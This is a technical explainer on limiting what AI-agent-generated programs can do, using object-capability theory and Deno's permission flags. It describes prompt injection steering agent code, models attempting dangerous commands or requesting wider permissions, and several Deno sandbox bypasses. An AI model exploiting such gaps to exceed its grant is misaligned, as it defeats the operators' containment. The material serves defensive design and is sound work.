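# Explicit capability grants for running model-generated code

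## Why model-generated code needs an explicit grant

An AI agent is a language model that can ask an application to run tools, which are functions such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. Increasingly, the model writes a short program that calls many tools, rather than requesting them one at a time, and the application runs the program immediately. Someone then has to decide what the program may do. An explicit grant records that decision for one program by listing what it may read, change or send, and the program can't do anything that isn't listed.

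Security researchers have studied how to run untrusted code since the 1960s. Agents make the problem more pressing because they can write a new program for every request and run it within seconds, often before anyone has read it.

### From tool calls to programs

In the older arrangement, the model makes one tool call at a time. Varda and Pai describe how this works in *Code Mode*. The model emits a special marker with no equivalent in ordinary text, then a small structured message with the tool's name and arguments, then a closing marker. The software around the model pauses it, the application runs the tool, and the result goes back into the model's input. The model has to wait for this result before choosing its next step, so the application has an obvious point at which to refuse a call.

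This becomes slow and expensive as the calls multiply. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of finding which members of a 20-person team have overspent their travel budgets. With single calls, the application fetches each person's expenses separately, and the model has to read more than 2,000 expense lines and add them up itself. A single script can instead fetch all the expenses, add them up and print only the two or three names of people over budget.

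Several companies now sell this as a product. Cloudflare's Code Mode, from September 2025, gives the model a single tool for running code, and that code calls all the other tools as ordinary functions. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* runs each JavaScript program in a fresh, isolated runtime that can reach the outside only through tools enabled for that request. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* does much the same with Python in a container, where the code pauses at each tool call and resumes when the customer's application returns a result. The idea predates all three, and Cloudflare's *Codemode* page credits a research system, CodeAct.

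Programs are better than direct tool calls only for some tasks. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, Anthropic found that programs reduced billed input tokens (the units of text customers pay for) by roughly 38 percent with no change in accuracy. On a customer-service benchmark where each turn needs only one or two calls, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8 percent. In its *Code Mode* documentation of June 2026, Cloudflare still labels the feature experimental. So most applications will probably use both programs and direct tool calls for some time.

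The important change for security is that the model writes a plan with loops and branches in advance, and the plan then runs without the model. If a mistaken tool call is inside a loop, it repeats on every iteration. OpenAI advises developers to keep writes and approval-sensitive actions as direct calls by default, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". This advice is sensible, and it implies that the boundary is harder to see when the calls come from inside a program.

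### One client's invoices

Take a small firm whose bookkeeper asks an agent to add up what one client, Harlow, still owes and to send the figure to Harlow's accounts department. The model might write this:

```
const invoices = await tools.list_invoices({ client: "harlow", status: "unpaid" });
const total = invoices.reduce((sum, inv) => sum + inv.amount, 0);
await tools.send_email({
  to: "accounts@harlow.example",
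  text: `Unpaid invoices: ${invoices.length}. Total due: ${total}.`
});
```

A *guest program* is code that a model has written and that runs on the model's behalf. The firm's application is the *host*, which holds the credentials, the tools and the policy. The host runs the guest program by passing it to an *executor*, the engine or sandbox that evaluates it. A sandbox is an environment sealed off from everything around it.

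The executor can do the addition in the second line by itself. It has no invoices, so the first line has to go back to the host over the *bridge*, the narrow interface through which a guest program calls the host. The host looks up `list_invoices` in its *tool catalog*, the set of tools it has registered for this run, sends the request to the accounting system with its own credentials, and passes the rows back. Both `list_invoices` and `send_email` are *nested calls* because a running guest program makes them. If the model requested the same tools itself, they would be direct calls.

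Real systems divide the work similarly. In Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, the executor runs one block of code and keeps no state afterwards, connectors link the host's services to the sandbox, and a separate runtime intercepts every call before a connector acts on it. The generated code never receives the credentials behind a connector. Varda and Pai conclude that the model "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys". That is true as long as no tool returns the keys, but the code can still misuse the access they provide, because while the program runs, the host adds a valid key to every request it forwards, including harmful ones.

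### Why the host should not trust the program

Treating a program as untrusted means designing the host to stay safe whatever the program does. This doesn't require assuming that the model means harm. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, a guide to a software library for building agents, lists plain model error first among the ways generated code can do damage. It rates the risk as low, but notes that people have observed models attempting dangerous commands while trying to be helpful. In the invoice program, if the model makes the small mistake of leaving out `client: "harlow"`, the total sent to Harlow could cover every client the firm has.

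The other common cause is text that the model has read. Language models take instructions and information through the same channel, so a web page or an email can contain sentences that work as instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. If the model found Harlow's address in an old email thread before it wrote the program, anyone who wrote in that thread could have influenced the code. But the host delivers the invoices to the program while it runs, and the model sees only the program's final output. A hostile note on an invoice therefore cannot change this program unless the program executes the note as code, a risk that Anthropic warns developers about. If the program prints the note, however, the model reads it, and the note can influence the next program.

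In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue that better training alone cannot solve this problem. A model trained never to do something refrains only with some probability, which depends on the input. If a probabilistic check stops 99 percent of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for the one percent that get through. They recommend enforcement by deterministic mechanisms outside the model.

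A host can also inspect each program before it runs. This works better for code than for a stream of single calls, because the whole plan can be read in advance, and Christodorescu and colleagues describe two research systems, CaMeL and FIDES, that take advantage of this. Filtering suspicious code is weaker. NVIDIA points out that attackers can get past filters through trusted library functions or behaviour that appears only at run time, and concludes that the host has to contain the execution itself. Inspection is useful as an extra layer, but a host that relies on it must recognise every harmful program, which is unnecessary if the host limits what any program can reach.

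The developer of a phone app writes it for a fixed purpose and declares which permissions it needs, and a reviewer can compare the declaration with the code. An agent has no such developer and, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, no fixed program to analyse. It has only a plain-language request, which may change a minute later. Because no developer has declared which permissions the generated code needs, the host has to state them.

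### Inheriting everything, or starting with nothing

Most programs on most computers get their power from the account they run in. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* uses Solitaire as an example. The game has to draw in its window, respond to the mouse and perhaps save one file. On all the widely used operating systems in 2003, it could also read the user's email and sell what it found, without breaking any of the system's rules. *Ambient authority* is power like this, which a program has merely because of the account or process it runs in.

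If the bookkeeper's agent had run the invoice program as an ordinary script on her laptop, the program would have had the same access she has, including to every client's invoices, her mail archive and her saved passwords. Some agent software has worked roughly this way. In the 2025 version of its guide, Hugging Face says that its code agent runs generated code in the user's own environment by default. A purpose-built interpreter blocks any import the user has not listed, but Hugging Face does not claim that this is completely secure and recommends a remote sandbox to anyone who wants to be careful.

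User accounts are also too coarse a unit for granting access. An access control list names who may use a resource, and someone has to keep it up to date. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains that this is hard when the users of a resource keep appearing and disappearing, so in practice the lists name stable things such as user accounts. A guest program may exist for only two seconds. If the list names the bookkeeper's account, her invoice program gets the same access as anything else that runs under that account.

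The alternative is a *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. Miller and Shapiro trace the model to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn and illustrate it with two Unix commands that copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The first command passes two names to the program `cp`, which then has to open the files itself. Since the user might have typed any names at all, `cp` needs the power to open any file the user can open. In the second, the user's shell opens both files first and hands them to `cat` already open. Those two open files are capabilities, and `cat` needs nothing else to do the job. (On an ordinary Unix system it has the rest of the user's power anyway. It just has no need of it.)

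A well-built executor hands the guest program specific resources, as a shell hands `cat` an open file, but removes the other permissions that `cat` would still have. OpenAI's runtime has no direct network access, no general-purpose filesystem, no way to start other programs and no memory of earlier runs. Somebody has to deliberately add any ability beyond pure computation. *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, by Varda, Pai and Gupta, describes a program with no internet access that receives one object representing a chat room and uses it to find recent messages from a user called Alice.

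Even this small example grants too much, because the chat-room object has functions for both reading history and posting messages, and the task needs only the first. The principle of *least privilege* holds that a program should have only the rights its task requires. An empty sandbox is a good place to start, but whether the program ends up with only those rights depends on what the host adds to the sandbox.

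### The ideal grant

A *grant* is the explicit statement of what one guest program may do. For the invoice program the ideal one has two lines:

```
read: the unpaid invoices of client "harlow"
send: one message, to accounts@harlow.example
```

Anything else fails. Under this grant, the program with the missing client filter gets an error, or at worst Harlow's own invoices. If injected text steers a program towards another recipient, the program cannot send to it. `list_invoices` accepts any client and `send_email` accepts any address, so a host that only registers the two tools grants much more than these two lines do. The grant does not check the arithmetic, and the one permitted message could still contain the wrong figure. A cautious host might follow OpenAI's advice and let the program compute the total while the model sends it by a direct call, with the bookkeeper's approval.

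Christodorescu and colleagues sketch a similar policy for an agent that has to comment on one issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but may not touch anything else on the site or in the browser session. They present this as both a model to copy and an unsolved problem, because the policy exists only once someone has stated the task, and people state tasks loosely. The bookkeeper, for example, never gave an address. If the host copies one from the model's program, and the model took it from an email thread, the second line of the grant depends on text that the host had reason to distrust. The host would do better to take the address from the client's record in the accounting system.

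Holding a program to two such lines raises three questions for the host. The first is what the grant explicitly allows, whether it is written as permission flags, sandbox settings or a list of registered tools. The second is what the program can actually do under that grant, since a program with few permissions of its own can still cause large effects through other parts of the system. The third is what must accompany each nested call so that the host can tell on whose behalf it is made, whether policy allows it, how to record it and when to stop it.

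## When a program gains authority it was not given

The host carries out the invoice program's nested calls, so the program can cause many effects that are missing from a list of the operations it can perform itself.

### Permission and authority

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a dissertation on combining programs that may be hostile to each other, distinguishes a program's *permissions* from its *authority*. Permissions are the operations the program may perform on whatever it can access directly. Authority is every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs. In Miller's example, Bob has no permission to write to `/etc/passwd`, the file in which a Unix system lists its user accounts, but Alice does, and she writes whatever Bob asks her to. Bob therefore has the authority to change the file, even though he isn't listed in the file's permission settings.

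The invoice program has permission to call two functions. If `send_email` accepts any address, the program has the authority to email anyone. If the host has fixed the address, the program has the authority to email only one department at Harlow. The permission looks the same in both cases. Miller points out that "least privilege" could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. The host should aim for least authority when it runs a guest program, because a wrongly sent invoice does the same damage whichever component sent it.

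A program's permissions are easy to list, but its authority depends on how every program it acts through behaves, which nobody can predict exactly in general. Miller instead calculates an upper bound, a set of effects certain to include every effect the program could cause. A *topology-based* bound is based only on which objects hold references to which others, on the assumption that each object will do the worst it can. A *behaviour-based* bound also includes information about what a few trusted objects actually do. The topology-based bound is easy to work out but often so large that it rules out harmless arrangements, while the behaviour-based bound is tighter but requires someone to read the trusted code.

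### What counts as minting

A guest program *mints authority* when it gains authority that its grant did not give it and that no one entitled to add authority has added.

A grant takes effect as a set of references, and it conveys everything the program can do through them, given how the objects behind them actually behave. A host that registers an unrestricted `send_email` has conveyed the power to write to anyone, even if the intent was to allow messages only to Harlow. A program that then writes to a stranger is using authority it was given, because the host granted too much. A person or policy with the right to add authority can also do so during the run, as when the bookkeeper approves a second message. The program cannot approve its own request, and text in an email it reads cannot approve it either.

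Let *A*(*t*) be the set of effects the program can bring about at time *t*, and *C*(*t*) the set that its grant and any entitled additions convey by then. The program gains no authority it was not given as long as *A*(*t*) ⊆ *C*(*t*) throughout the run.

The host can fix an overly broad grant by writing a narrower one. But if the program can mint capabilities, a narrower grant won't help, and someone has to fix the executor or the bridge.

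### Four ways to come to hold a reference

In Miller's model, an object consists of code and a store of references to other objects, and objects affect each other only by sending messages along those references. This makes it possible to list all four ways an object can get a reference.

*Initial conditions* are the references an object holds when the analysis begins. For a guest program, these include anything built into the executor's environment, such as a network function that nobody removed. *Parenthood* means that when one object creates another, the creator initially holds the only reference to it. *Endowment* means that the creator gives the new object some of its own references, which is how the host supplies `list_invoices` and `send_email`.

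*Introduction* requires a third party that holds references to two objects and sends one of them a message containing a reference to the other. A tool's reply can do this. For example, `list_invoices` normally returns rows of plain data, but if a careless developer made it return a live database connection, the reply would give the guest program access to the whole database.

Miller summarizes the rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If two groups of objects hold no references to each other, and no third party holds references into both, the groups can never become connected, because nothing can pass either group a reference to the other.

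### The no-minting argument

The argument that a guest program cannot mint authority, and can do only what the host intended, has four premises:

1. The program starts with only the references in its grant.
2. It cannot forge a reference.
3. New references reach it only through existing ones.
4. No object in the grant hands back more, or does more, than the host intended.

The first three premises confine the program to whatever is reachable from its grant. At the start, it holds only the granted references. The host is entitled to send it more during a run. Any other new reference must come from an object the program created, which holds only what the program gave it, or from an object it can already reach, which can pass on only what that object can reach. So at each step the program stays inside the reachable part of the graph, and since it can affect objects only through references, it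 cannot affect anything outside.

The program may still be able to reach far more than the host wanted. The fourth premise limits its authority to what the host intended.

Suppose the host gives the invoice program two narrow tools. `harlow_unpaid` takes no arguments and returns Harlow's unpaid invoices. `email_harlow` accepts a text, sends it to Harlow's accounts department, and works once. The graph has five nodes:

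```
guest program --> harlow_unpaid --> accounting system
guest program --> email_harlow  --> mail service
```

The guest program can reach all four other nodes, so the topology-based bound includes every client's records and mail to any address. The program would actually have all that authority if the tools passed on their own connections. The host then reads the code of the two tools and finds that one returns only plain data, while the other ignores everything except the text and refuses a second call. This reduces the bound to the two lines of the ideal grant.

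This reasoning does not depend on the guest program's code, so it holds even if that code is hostile. The bookkeeper's saved passwords are not in the graph, and no path leads to them. If the accounting system can order bank payments, however, the bank belongs in the graph as a sixth node. The program can also put anything it has learned into its one message, so a permitted tool can leak data without any minting.

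### An invoice number used as a key

The second premise fails when a host treats something guessable as a capability. Suppose the host grants invoice 1042 by giving the program that number, and the accounting system returns an invoice to anyone who presents a valid one. The program can add one to get 1043, and it has then minted access to an invoice that may belong to another client. (One could also say that the host granted a lookup function covering every number, and so over-granted. The invoice gets out on either description.)

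Miller calls numbers and text "knowledge limited". A program that can work out which number it needs has that number, whether it is 7 or somebody's private key.

Guessing a long random string is hopeless, since 128 random bits allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. But because the string is data, the program can print it for the model to read or put it in an email, and anyone who sees it then has access too.

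A safer design is for the host to keep the real reference and give the program a small number that has meaning only in a table for that run. Unix handles open files this way. A program refers to "file 3", and the operating system looks up which file that is for that program. A guest program that guesses 2 gets either whatever the host put in slot 2 of that program's table or an error, and the number is useless to anyone else. Many bridges carry only text and numbers, so their hosts need this kind of table to provide anything like a true capability.

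### Programs that write programs

In Miller's model, a guest program gains no authority by assembling a string of JavaScript and evaluating it, even though no one inspected the string beforehand. Evaluation creates a new object from code and a set of references. The code is data and carries no authority. The references must come from the program doing the evaluating, so the new object can have at most that program's authority. Deno, a JavaScript runtime, follows this rule for evaluated code.

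The rule holds only if the evaluator adds no authority of its own. Miller uses the term *magic name* for a name in the code that the evaluator silently connects to a source of authority. In Java, certain names always lead to built-in system classes, a few of which carry real power, and whoever loads the code cannot withhold them. On Unix, a newly started program can make system calls that exceed the authority its parent gave it. A guest program that manages to start an ordinary Unix process from inside a restricted interpreter may therefore mint authority, gaining the full power of the account.

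Miller's own programming language, E, breaks the rule slightly because its loader recognises a few magic names, such as `true` and `throw`. These names carry no authority, and Miller calls the violation "mostly harmless", though he says it should be fixed. A host can test its executor in the same way by listing every name that new code can use without being given it and checking what each one can do.

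### Two programs that pool their grants

Suppose one guest program can read Harlow's invoices but cannot send mail, and another can send mail to anyone but cannot read the invoices. If the two can communicate, together they can send the invoices to any address, which neither grant allows by itself.

Wallach, Balfanz, Dean and Felten raised this problem in a 1997 paper on Java security, which Miller and colleagues quote. Wallach and colleagues argued that if two programs can exchange references, they can share their capabilities without the system's involvement, so the system has to trust every program that holds a capability. Miller and colleagues reply that the programs first need a channel between them, which a capability system can withhold because the channel is itself a reference that somebody has to grant.

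The reply is right. When the host connects two programs, it gives each one access to whatever the other will do for it. This creates no new authority, and the pair can never go beyond what is reachable from the two grants together. The host should therefore judge them as a single program holding both grants.

This argument holds only if the host knows about every channel. A shared temporary folder, or a global variable that survives from one run to the next, lets two programs communicate even though neither grant mentions it. Each program then starts with access that its grant doesn't list, so the first premise is false. Miller excludes standard Java and Smalltalk from his model partly because their global variables allow this. Giving each program a fresh runtime, as OpenAI does, removes many of these channels.

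Miller also leaves aside *covert channels*, such as one program signaling to another by varying its load on the processor. Such a channel could carry an invoice total or a secret string, but not a reference that exists only in the host's table, which is another reason to keep references there.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The best-known failure of the fourth premise happened in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy (1988) calls it "a nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy*. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the language and wrote them to a file called STAT in its own directory, so the operators gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.

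The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed this because of the licence, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy has trouble finding a mistake. The code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct, and became wrong only when the operators added the licence. The compiler could not sensibly refuse every file in the directory, because some users might have legitimate access there. A special check for BILL would have protected only one of several sensitive files. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and could not indicate which it was using for a particular file. A trusted program that is led, like this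 compiler, into using its own authority for a caller who lacks it is called a *confused deputy*.

The incident created no new authority. The customer never obtained a reference to BILL, and the compiler used only the licence it had, which the operators were entitled to grant. By granting it, they unknowingly gave anyone who could run the compiler and knew the right file name the authority to destroy the bills.

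Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use before opening a file. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the call covered only file access, not other kinds of authority. In Hardy's preferred solution, the compiler holds a capability for STAT, and the customer supplies a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer without access to BILL has no capability for that file to supply.

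Every nested call puts the host in the compiler's position. In `list_invoices({ client: "harlow" })`, the guest program supplies the name and the host supplies the credentials, so a program that requests another client's invoices will get them unless the host checks. A tighter sandbox would not prevent this, because the program is using the bridge as its designers intended. `harlow_unpaid` avoids the problem by not letting the program choose the client. But as Miller and colleagues note, no security model stops people from writing bad programs, and a deputy can still use the right reference for the wrong purpose.

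### What a host can check in advance

Ideally, a host could automatically check whether a proposed grant could ever lead to a user or program gaining a right it should not have. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether such a check is possible. Their model is a table with a row for each user or running program, a column for each resource, and a set of rights in each cell. A fixed list of commands can change the table. Each command tests for certain rights and, if they are present, performs simple steps such as entering a right in a cell or creating a new row.

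A command *leaks* a right if it adds that right to a cell that did not contain it, even if it immediately deletes the right. A starting table is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. Whoever tests for safety first removes the subjects they trust not to pass the right on, since otherwise the answer would nearly always be "unsafe".

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. They built a table that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each row stands for one cell of the machine's tape, the rights in the row record the symbol written there, and the commands carry out the machine's moves. The table leaks a particular right exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and it was already known that no algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will do so.

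The difficulty of the question depends partly on what the commands can do. If they cannot create new rows or columns, an algorithm can answer it, though probably only in time that grows exponentially with the size of the table. The question is undecidable even if commands cannot delete anything, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides. Harrison and colleagues found that it is also solvable when every command performs a single step, but they considered this case too restricted to describe interesting systems. Tripunitara and Li later found a faulty assumption in the analysis of how hard this case is and corrected the proof in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

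The main result leaves room for proofs about particular systems. The researchers who proved it noted this in 1976, warning against the common reading that checking is hopeless, and Miller counts at least three systems for which safety has been proved decidable. The classic example is the *take-grant* model, in which a program with a "take" right over another may copy that program's rights, and one with a "grant" right over another may pass its own rights to it. Rights can spread only along chains of these links, so the check is essentially a search for a chain. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, Jones, Lipton and Snyder showed in 1976 that the time needed is linear in the size of the system, so doubling the size roughly doubles the time. Lipton and Snyder published further work on the algorithm in 1977.

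A host that runs guest programs can make permissions even easier to check by fixing the tools before the run, giving the program no way to create tools or change anyone's grant, and returning only plain data. The table of permissions then stays the same throughout the run, so reading it is enough to check it.

The remaining work is to check what each tool does, which is practical if the tools are few, short and specific. `harlow_unpaid` might take five minutes to review. A tool that accepts any database query is much harder to review, because its behaviour depends on the query, which is itself a program written by the guest. Letting guest programs start other agents and choose their grants adds a different difficulty, because the host then has to predict how the table of grants will change.

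Even a good proof covers only the model, not its implementation. Shapiro (2004) reports that EROS, an operating system based entirely on capabilities, has a decidable access model and a verified mechanism for confining programs, but that its implementation is not verified "and won't be". A bug in an executor can likewise make any of the first three premises false, even if the host has drawn its graph carefully.

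### Objections to capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* answers three long-standing objections. The first is that capabilities and access control lists are the same information arranged differently. In a table of rights, each column is a resource's access list and each row is a program's list of capabilities. Miller and colleagues reply that a table shows rights at a single moment, while security depends on the rules for changing them. In an object-capability system, Alice can give Bob access to a resource only if she has access to both Bob and the resource, and the table does not record that rule. This answer is convincing, though the paper acknowledges that some of the other differences it lists hold only for access-list systems as people have built them.

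Another objection is that capability systems cannot stop authority from spreading. Boebert argued this in 1984 using an example of two programs, one cleared for secret material and one not. The uncleared program has a capability to write to a public storage area, and it stores a copy of that capability there. The cleared program, which may read public material, picks up the copy and uses it to write secrets where anyone can read them.

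Miller and colleagues answer that most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so permission to read data from an area does not include permission to take capabilities out of it. They concede that Boebert is right about any system that does not distinguish the two. A host that hands out access tokens as strings has this problem, and their reply does not apply to it unless the host keeps the tokens on its own side of the bridge.

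The last of the three objections is that no one can take a capability back. Miller and colleagues agree that this is literally true, but the owner can hand out a reference to an intermediary and later tell the intermediary to stop forwarding requests, a technique Redell described in 1974. This works if the resource never gives the other party a direct reference to itself. Miller and Shapiro trace the supposed proofs that revocation is impossible to an analysis that looked only at how references were arranged and ignored what the programs holding them do.

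On a cryptography mailing list in 2015, Jerry Leichter called the paper by Miller and colleagues "a nice piece of work" but complained that "it cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the model. This seems unfair as a criticism of the reply on revocation, since an intermediary is an ordinary object and needs no extension. It is fairer as a criticism of the reply to Boebert, which depends on a particular kind of capability system.

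Peter Gutmann, in the same discussion, accused Miller and colleagues of choosing their examples carefully and proposing solutions that need not work in practice. Working systems such as KeyKOS, which Hardy helped to build, are evidence against this. But KeyKOS was designed around capabilities from the start, and Hardy reports that systems that added them to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. A small executor that starts with no tools is closer to KeyKOS in this respect than a general-purpose operating system is, so Gutmann's criticism applies less to it. The criticism applies more once the host adds ordinary libraries, files and network access.

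## Deno permission flags

Deno is a runtime, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and supplies the functions for opening files, using the network and starting other programs. *Secure by Default?* (Theobald, 2026) describes it as a second attempt by Ryan Dahl, who created Node.js, the leading runtime of this kind. A Node program can by default access whatever its user can, but a Deno program starts with almost no access to the machine. Whoever launches it grants permissions with command-line flags.

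JavaScript by itself cannot open a file or a network connection. It has to call functions that Deno provides, which check the program's permissions before they act. According to Deno, the runtime enforces this model without depending on the operating system. That independence makes the flags easy to use, but most criticism of them also starts with it.

### What the flags allow

| Flag | What the program may do | How the host can narrow it |
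|---|---|---|
| `--allow-read` | Read files and list directories | Files or directories |
| `--allow-write` | Create and change files | Files or directories |
| `--allow-net` | Contact servers and accept connections | Server names or IP addresses, with an optional port |
| `--allow-env` | Read and set environment variables (named settings that often hold passwords and keys) | Variable names, or a prefix such as `AWS_*` |
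| `--allow-run` | Start other programs | Program names |
| `--allow-sys` | Look up facts about the machine, such as its name or memory | Names of the lookup functions |
| `--allow-ffi` | Load native libraries, which are compiled machine code | Files or directories |
| `--allow-import` | Load code from the web | Server names |

A flag without a value grants the whole category. `--allow-read=./data` covers one directory and everything below it, while `--allow-read` alone covers nearly every file the user's account can open. A server name doesn't include its subdomains, so `example.com` does not cover `mail.example.com`, but `*.example.com` does. `--allow-all`, or `-A`, turns off the checks and gives the program the same access it would have in Node.

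Deno 1.36 added a `--deny-` counterpart for each of these flags. The deny flag takes precedence where the two overlap, so `--allow-read=/etc --deny-read=/etc/hosts` allows reads from `/etc` except for `/etc/hosts`. Deno may prompt the user at the terminal for a permission that no flag covers, but it refuses a denied permission without prompting.

Deny rules are riskier than allow rules because they fail open. The macOS file system treats different Unicode spellings of a name as the same file, but Deno compared the raw bytes until version 2.7.14. Before that fix, a program could reach a denied file by using another spelling of its name, according to Lutra Security's *Deno Permission Bypass via Unicode Normalization Mismatch on macOS (APFS)* (2026). With an allow rule, the same mismatch would only have caused a refusal. JuliaLang's advisory *JLSEC-2026-109* describes another bug, since fixed,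 in which Deno granted access when `--allow-read` and `--deny-read` were both set without a list. There is little reason to combine the flags this way, but a host that uses only allow lists avoids errors in deny rules.

A refused operation throws a `NotCapable` error (`PermissionDenied` in earlier versions), which the program can catch and continue running. Some libraries can handle a missing file but not a refusal, so Deno 2.6 added `--ignore-read` and `--ignore-env`, which make the forbidden file or variable appear not to exist. The plain error is usually better for a guest program, because a model that sees "not found" may conclude that a client has no records when the program had no permission to look.

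### The invoice program on the command line

To run the invoice program under Deno, the host first needs a bridge. Suppose it listens for nested calls on port 8700 of its own machine, which programs there can reach at the address 127.0.0.1. The host also writes a short module, `tools.ts`, that turns `tools.list_invoices(...)` into a request to that port, and it adds a line to the top of the model's code to import the module. The command is then:

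```
deno run --no-prompt --cached-only --allow-net=127.0.0.1:8700 invoice.ts
```

`--no-prompt` makes an operation that lacks permission fail instead of waiting for someone to answer a prompt in the terminal. `--cached-only` stops Deno from downloading code it doesn't already have.

When the program calls `tools.list_invoices`, the module sends a request to the bridge's address using `fetch`, the standard JavaScript function for network requests. Deno checks the address and port against the flag, finds a match and opens the connection. The host then handles the nested call and sends the rows back. The flags don't include the accounting system's address because the guest program never contacts that system.

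If Harlow pays in euros, the model might add a line that fetches the day's exchange rate from `rates.example`. No granted permission covers that server, so Deno throws `NotCapable` without sending the request. If the program doesn't catch the error, it stops. Deno doesn't undo anything the program did earlier, so if the line comes after `send_email`, Harlow already has the message.

Deno's permission errors end with advice to rerun the program with the missing flag. This helps developers, but if a model is given the message, its output may include a request for the wider flag. The host should set the flags from its own policy, never from the model's output.

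The command needlessly blocks a harmless request for an exchange rate, and it allows far too much by letting every nested call through the one permitted port, however broad the call is. Deno's flags cover files, servers and programs, but they can't limit a call to "Harlow's unpaid invoices" or "one message". The tools behind the port have to enforce those limits.

A host could drop the network flag by starting the guest program itself and carrying nested calls over the program's standard input and output, the text streams that connect it to whatever started it. Every Deno program can use these streams without permission, so the guest program would need no `--allow-` flag.

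### One thread, one set of permissions

In Deno, all code on the same thread (a single sequence of execution inside a process) has the same permissions, including `tools.ts`, the model's code and any package that either of them imports. *NodeShield*, a 2025 paper on restricting what individual Node packages can do, observes that the permission systems of Node and Deno are not "dependency aware" and presents this as a weakness against tampered packages. For guest programs, it means that if `tools.ts` needs permission to read a password file, the model's code gets that permission too, so the host should keep passwords on its own side of the bridge.

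Code that a program runs with `eval` also has the permissions of the thread that evaluated it, and Deno places almost no restriction on where that code comes from. As in Miller's model, evaluating code adds no authority, but the host has to assume that unreviewed code can use any permission granted to the reviewed program.

The host can give some code fewer permissions by running it in a *worker*, a separate thread that exchanges messages with the main program. Deno recommends putting untrusted code in a worker with a reduced permission set, so that it doesn't inherit all the main program's permissions. For example, the main program could hold the connection to port 8700 while the model's code runs in a worker with no permissions and requests invoices by message. The main program then becomes part of the bridge, and someone has to read its code as carefully as the tools' code.

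Deno lets repeated runs of the same application share data through built-in storage. The Deno permission reference lists several storage functions, including `localStorage`, that need no read or write permission. A host that launches every guest program as the same application may therefore let those programs exchange data without any grant for it. The storage functions can also fill up the disk.

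### Code that loads without a check

Before Deno runs a program, it loads the *static module graph*, which consists of every module the program imports by a fixed name, every module those modules import, and so on. Deno does this without checking permissions, so the invoice program can import `tools.ts` without `--allow-read`. The exemption also covers calls to `import()` whose argument is a literal string. If the program computes the name while it runs, as in `import(someVariable)`, Deno checks the read permission for a local file and the import permission for a web address.

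The exemption applies only to loading a module, and the usual checks apply once it runs. This is reasonable when a developer has written the program and only the packages are suspect, because the developer has chosen what to import, but a guest program's imports are chosen by its untrusted author. Deno can load JSON files as modules, so a program without read permission may still be able to read a JSON settings file, which might contain a password. A host can reject any import it didn't add itself, and should keep such files where the process can't access them.

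Importing remote modules can also leak data, because requesting a web address sends that address to a server, and the address can contain data. In *Welcome to Jurassic Park*, their 2025 study of Deno's security, AlHamdan and Staicu examined versions that accepted imports from any server. They showed that a program with read and write permissions, but no network permission, could use these imports to send out the contents of a file on a later run. They write that Deno's security team was at first reluctant to accept the report but then decided to restrict the import mechanism.

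By default, Deno now imports code only from seven servers (`deno.land`, `jsr.io`, `esm.sh`, `raw.esm.sh`, `cdn.jsdelivr.net`, `raw.githubusercontent.com` and `gist.githubusercontent.com`). The Deno project calls these trusted registries and doesn't expect them to leak data through the URLs people request. A program can also import any package from npm, the main JavaScript package registry. The host can replace the seven servers with its own list after `--allow-import`, or remove a single one with `--deny-import`.

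Deno's permission reference is inconsistent about whether computed imports can use these servers by default. According to one passage they can, but according to another they also need the `--allow-import` flag. Developers whose host depends on this behavior should test it in the version of Deno they run. It matters less with `--cached-only`, which prevents Deno from downloading anything new.

Deno loads a worker's script the way it loads a module whose name is computed at run time. For a local script, it checks read permission for the script and everything the script statically imports. It uses the permissions of the thread that created the worker, so a worker with no permissions can still load local modules if the main program has broad read access. Code that the host supplies as text through a `data:` or `blob:` URL needs no permission to load.

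These rules are complicated, and Deno has sometimes applied them incorrectly. JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-98* describes early versions in which static imports inside a dynamically loaded module could bypass the permission checks. More recently, in one configuration for Node packages, a package with a misleading description of its contents could make Deno's module loader read files outside the permitted directories. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-49406* (2026) lists version 2.7.12 as the fix.

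### Gaining and giving up permissions during a run

Without `--no-prompt`, a guest program run from a terminal can gain permissions while it runs. When it attempts something that no flag covers, Deno pauses it and prints a prompt. The user can type `y` to allow the request, `n` to refuse it or `A` to allow everything in that category. If the bookkeeper types `A` when the program tries to fetch the exchange rate, she lets it connect to any server on the internet. A program can also trigger the prompt before it needs the permission by calling `Deno.permissions.request`.

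Deno's principle is that code cannot escalate its privileges without the user's consent, and approving a permission prompt is one way to give that consent. The user is entitled to grant this authority, so the program hasn't created any for itself. But this holds only if she understood what she was approving. The prompt appears in the same terminal that the program writes to, and JuliaLang's *Deno is vulnerable to race condition via interactive permission prompt spoofing* describes how multithreaded programs could once overwrite it with a harmless-looking question.

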